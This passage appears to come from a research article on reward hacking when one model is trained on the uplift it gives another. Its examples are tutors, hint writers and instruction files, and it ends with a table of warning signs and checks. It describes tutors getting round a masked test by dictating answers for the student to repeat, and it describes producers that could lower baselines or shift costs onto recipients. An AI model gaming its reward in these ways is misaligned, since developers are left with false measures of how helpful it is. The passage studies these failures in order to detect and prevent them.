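| Hands over the solution | 0.30 | −0.20 |

In TutorRL, the penalty for telling the student the answer has to outweigh the extra success that telling brings, but here telling should bring no extra success. Macina and colleagues used the same penalty for tutors with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

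The tutors still found ways around the test during development. Some told the student the answer and had the student repeat it, which put the tutor's words into the part of the dialogue the mask leaves visible. The correctness gate therefore also rejects dialogues in which the tutor dictates what the student should say. Macina and colleagues also read dialogues themselves and had a separate judge score how much of the work the student had done independently.

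### Why the tutor kept telling

Macina and colleagues trained four versions of a 4B tutor, three with one part of the method removed, to see what each part does. They gave all four the same masked test on variants of 494 new problems. The last column comes from a separate benchmark, MathDial, where a scoring model compares the tutor's next message with the one a human teacher wrote.

| Version | Normalised gain | Dialogues that handed over the solution | Preferred to the human teacher |
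|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without the variant problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without masking | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

The gains are almost the same, each with a margin of error of about 0.04. But the tutor still handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues without the gates and 31% with them, even though the masked test had stopped this from raising its score.

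Macina and colleagues conclude that training does not remove a behaviour that carries no penalty. Their training algorithm is a relative of GRPO, so if dialogues where the tutor gives the answer and dialogues where it teaches both earn 0.24, neither kind has an advantage. The tutor then keeps its initial habits, including a language model's strong tendency to answer questions. With the gates, giving the answer earns −0.2 instead of 0.24, so training discourages it.

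A tutor that tells the student the method can still raise the score when its words are hidden, because the student can restate the method and the mask doesn't hide the restatement. The student's own attempts during the dialogue also help it later. Macina and colleagues found that this student's gain levels off at about 0.24 whether it works out the answer or copies it.

Macina and colleagues trained each version in the ablation with only one random seed and tested only the 4B size. The student is a frozen model that keeps nothing after the dialogue, so its "learning" consists of notes in its context and may not resemble a person's. In the version without masking, 27% of the tutor's turns reached the student empty because the tutor's reasoning had used up the token limit, and 40% of dialogues ended early. An empty turn can't give anything away, so the 13% figure is probably too low and is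 weak evidence of what masking does.

The same fault makes it hard to tell how often the 4B tutor tended to give away the solution before training. The untrained version did so in only 17% of dialogues, but 70% of its turns were empty. The 61% rate after training could therefore reflect a tendency that training left unchanged or one that it strengthened. Larger tutors give better evidence of the full method's effect. The share of dialogues in which the tutor gave away the solution fell from 98% to 32% for a 14B tutor and stayed at 9% for the 27B one.

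A handover rate also depends on the judge's definition. Under Macina and colleagues' gate, a tutor hands over the solution if it names the key method before the student has attempted anything, even if it phrases this as a question. In their evaluation, the untrained Qwen model that TutorRL started from handed over the solution in 93% of dialogues, and the TutorRL tutor did so in 83%. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had reported a rate of 29% for the untrained model. The stricter definition probably explains much of the difference, though the prompts and problems also changed.

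### Lowering the baseline

Uplift is a difference, so it also rises if the recipient does worse without the artefact. The producer can cause this most easily when it and the recipient are the same model, because training the producer then changes the recipient too.

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to write a short thought before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text. The reward is how much the thought raises the log-probability of the correct token. Suppose the model gives that token a probability of 0.5 with a thought and 0.4 without one, for a reward of 0.32 bits. If the probability without a thought fell to 0.2, the reward would rise to 1.32 bits, even though the thoughts were no better.

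Hatamizadeh and colleagues take the baseline from a slowly changing copy of the model, which moves 0.1% of the way towards the current weights after each update. They describe the lag as a precaution against reward hacking, but it may matter less than they suggest, because all the thoughts in a group share the same baseline. It therefore cancels out of their published formula for the advantages, as it does in GRPO, so the choice of baseline affects the reported gain but not which thoughts the training favours.

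None of these experiments caught a producer lowering the baseline on purpose, so this is only a possibility for now. A producer that edits a shared store could also do it by deleting a useful file that someone else wrote and putting the same advice in its own file, which would then appear to help a great deal. An uplift that grows while the score with the artefact stays flat would be a sign of this. Developers can guard against it by measuring the unaided score with the original store before training starts, and by reporting both scores as well as the difference.

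A producer can't lower a prior that was measured in advance, but that prior can still be the wrong baseline. Macina and colleagues also saw tutors fill their turns with empty remarks and get credit for gains the student made by itself. The student's prior comes from attempts without dialogue, whereas a student in a dialogue has had several turns to think about a similar problem. Even the untrained 4B tutor, with 70% of its turns empty, produced a gain of 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the trained version.

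A sham tutor that replies "Go on" for the same number of turns would be a better baseline here. Subtracting the student's score after that dialogue from its score after the real tutor's dialogue would show whether the real tutor contributes anything.

### Fitting one recipient

A producer trained with one recipient can learn what suits only that recipient. Xiong and Tan measured this by moving *SkillOS* producers between recipients, so they trained EASE with several recipients. Some of this tailoring is legitimate, because advice should suit its recipient, but the gain is false when the developer claims that the artefact will help recipients in general.

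A stronger form of gaming the score would be to write text that helps one model for reasons unrelated to its content, such as a phrase that happens to make that model check its work. The experiments here don't show a producer learning to write such text. A developer could test for it by having another model paraphrase the text. If the paraphrase keeps the content but the gain disappears, the gain came from the wording.

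The direct check is to measure uplift on recipients that weren't used in training. Both tutoring methods used a single Llama student in training. Macina and colleagues then tried their 27B tutor with a different student, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and a judge rated how well the tutor gave support in steps. The tutor scored 0.96 out of 1, up from 0.60 before training. This shows that its manner carried over to another student, but the test didn't measure that student's later success, so we can't tell whether the student learned more.

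### Creating dependence

A recipient trained with an artefact can come to depend on it. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a 3B Qwen model trained on mathematics problems with hints in the prompt learned to copy the hint, and it failed when the hint was missing or wrong. Testing with a wrong hint is stricter because it also detects a model that can solve the problem unaided but copies the hint when there is one.

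In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent dependence on hints while training both models. When all eight of the recipient's attempts at a problem fail, the producer reads one failed attempt and the reference solution, then writes four hints. The recipient tries again eight times with each hint. It trains on the most useful set of attempts, and its final test has no hints.

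A hint that does the hard step for the recipient will produce correct attempts, but training on them may only teach the recipient to use hints. Xia and colleagues therefore measure *hint reliance*, an average over the correct attempts:

reliance = average of [log p(attempt | question, hint) − log p(attempt | question)]

If the recipient would have been just as likely to write the same solution without the hint, reliance is zero. They prove that

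unaided success rate ≥ success rate with the hint × e^(−reliance)

Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time with a hint. If the hint makes each correct attempt at most twice as likely, the model must succeed at least 25% of the time without it. If the hint can make correct attempts up to a hundred times as likely, that minimum falls to 0.5%. The producer's reward shrinks as this reliance on the hint grows, but the reward uses reliance per token, which doesn't guarantee a minimum unaided success rate.

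Reliance climbed steadily during training without this adjustment but stayed low with it. The table shows the average score on six mathematics tests without hints.

| Training | Llama 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Hints, reliance ignored | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| Hints, reliance reduces the reward | 24.6% | 44.2% |

Dependence therefore seems to have reduced the benefit, but the recipient still did better than with no hints. The differences are small, and Xia and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run.

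Low reliance also doesn't guarantee a good hint. One problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, and a hint presented as conceptual gives the expected answer as "a result just above 25". The diagonal is exactly 25, so the hint nearly gives away the answer, even though the method penalises hints that leak it.

A frozen recipient can't become dependent in this way. The risk applies to models in training, to agents that keep memories and to people. Throughout training, a developer can check for dependence by testing the recipient without the artefact and comparing it with a copy that trained for as long without the artefact.

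### Benefits that arrive after the reward

Good teachers withdraw their help as a student improves. Macina and colleagues classified the moves their 27B tutor made in 100 tutoring situations before and after training. The share of moves that supplied answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%, and the share that asked the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. But the share that set independent work fell to 0.0%.

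They attribute this to the length of the dialogue that earns the reward. Suppose that asking a student to finish a problem alone lowers the gain on that problem by 0.05 but raises success on each of the next five problems by 0.03. The student is better off by 0.10 overall. A reward measured only on the first problem includes the loss but not the later gains, so training removes the behaviour.

This is a *horizon effect*. The tutor does well on everything the reward measures, so it isn't cheating, but it loses a useful habit whose benefit comes too late to be measured. The effect can also encourage dependence, because if the tutor never withdraws help, nothing shows whether the student can manage without it.

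The obvious remedy is to reward the tutor for the student's success over a series of problems, with no tutor for the later ones. *SkillOS* already rewards its producer over groups of tasks. For tutoring, the frozen student would need to carry its notes from one problem to the next, since it retains nothing else. Macina and colleagues did not test this, and a longer series would make each reward noisier and require more compute.

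### Moving cost to the recipient

If the reward counts only success, a producer isn't penalized for making the recipient do more work. Suppose a producer writes a checklist that requires an agent to recheck every cell, which raises the agent's success rate from 50% to 52% and the cost of each attempted repair from $1 to $3. The producer's reward goes up, even though each additional success costs $100.

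The generated instruction files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested already make the recipient use more resources, and step counts show only part of the increase. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 took 12.7 steps per task with a generated file and 12.5 without one, but the cost rose from $0.32 to $0.43. Nobody had trained the producers of those files on the agents' success, so the extra cost was a side effect. It is still only a possibility that a producer would learn to increase its reward by making the recipient work harder.

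Artefacts can also save the recipient work. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, no method of supplying project documentation detectably improved correctness, but one selective method reduced wasted runs of the full test suite. The study covered three Python repositories and could have missed a gain in correctness of up to 10 to 15 points.

Penalties on length usually apply to the producer's text alone. EDUARDO's token limits cover the tutor's turns but not the student's, and they don't limit how many turns the tutor takes. After training, the 27B tutor took 9.5 turns per dialogue, up from 7.1, and almost half of its dialogues ran until they hit the turn limit. Making the student do more of the work is part of the aim of teaching, but for an agent billed by the token, the extra work would be a cost that the reward doesn't include.

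A developer can subtract the recipient's cost from the reward at a fixed rate. At 2 points of success per dollar, the spreadsheet agent scores 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48 without the checklist and 0.52 − 0.06 = 0.46 with it, so adding the checklist now lowers the reward. The rate has to reflect what a success is worth to the owner, or the producer will learn to save money by letting the recipient give up early.

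### Signs and checks

| Failure | Visible sign | Check | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over the answer | Large gain on the tested problem, little on similar ones | Test on a variant with the producer's words hidden, and penalise handovers | Observed in training |
| Lowering the baseline | Uplift grows while the score with the artefact stays flat | Measure the unaided score before training and report both scores | Possible |
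| Collecting the recipient's own gain | Empty or irrelevant artefacts still score well | Compare with a sham of the same length | Observed in training |
| Fitting one recipient | Gain shrinks with other models or after a paraphrase | Test on recipients left out of training | Loss on transfer observed; meaningless text that works on one model only possible |
| Creating dependence | Recipient fails when the artefact is missing or wrong | Test without the artefact throughout training, and with a wrong one | Observed in recipients that train with hints |
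| Losing delayed benefits | Habits that pay off later disappear | Reward success over several tasks, the later ones without help | Observed in one tutor |
| Moving cost to the recipient | More tokens, time or money for each success | Record the recipient's full cost and include it in the reward | Observed as a side effect; possible as a learned strategy |
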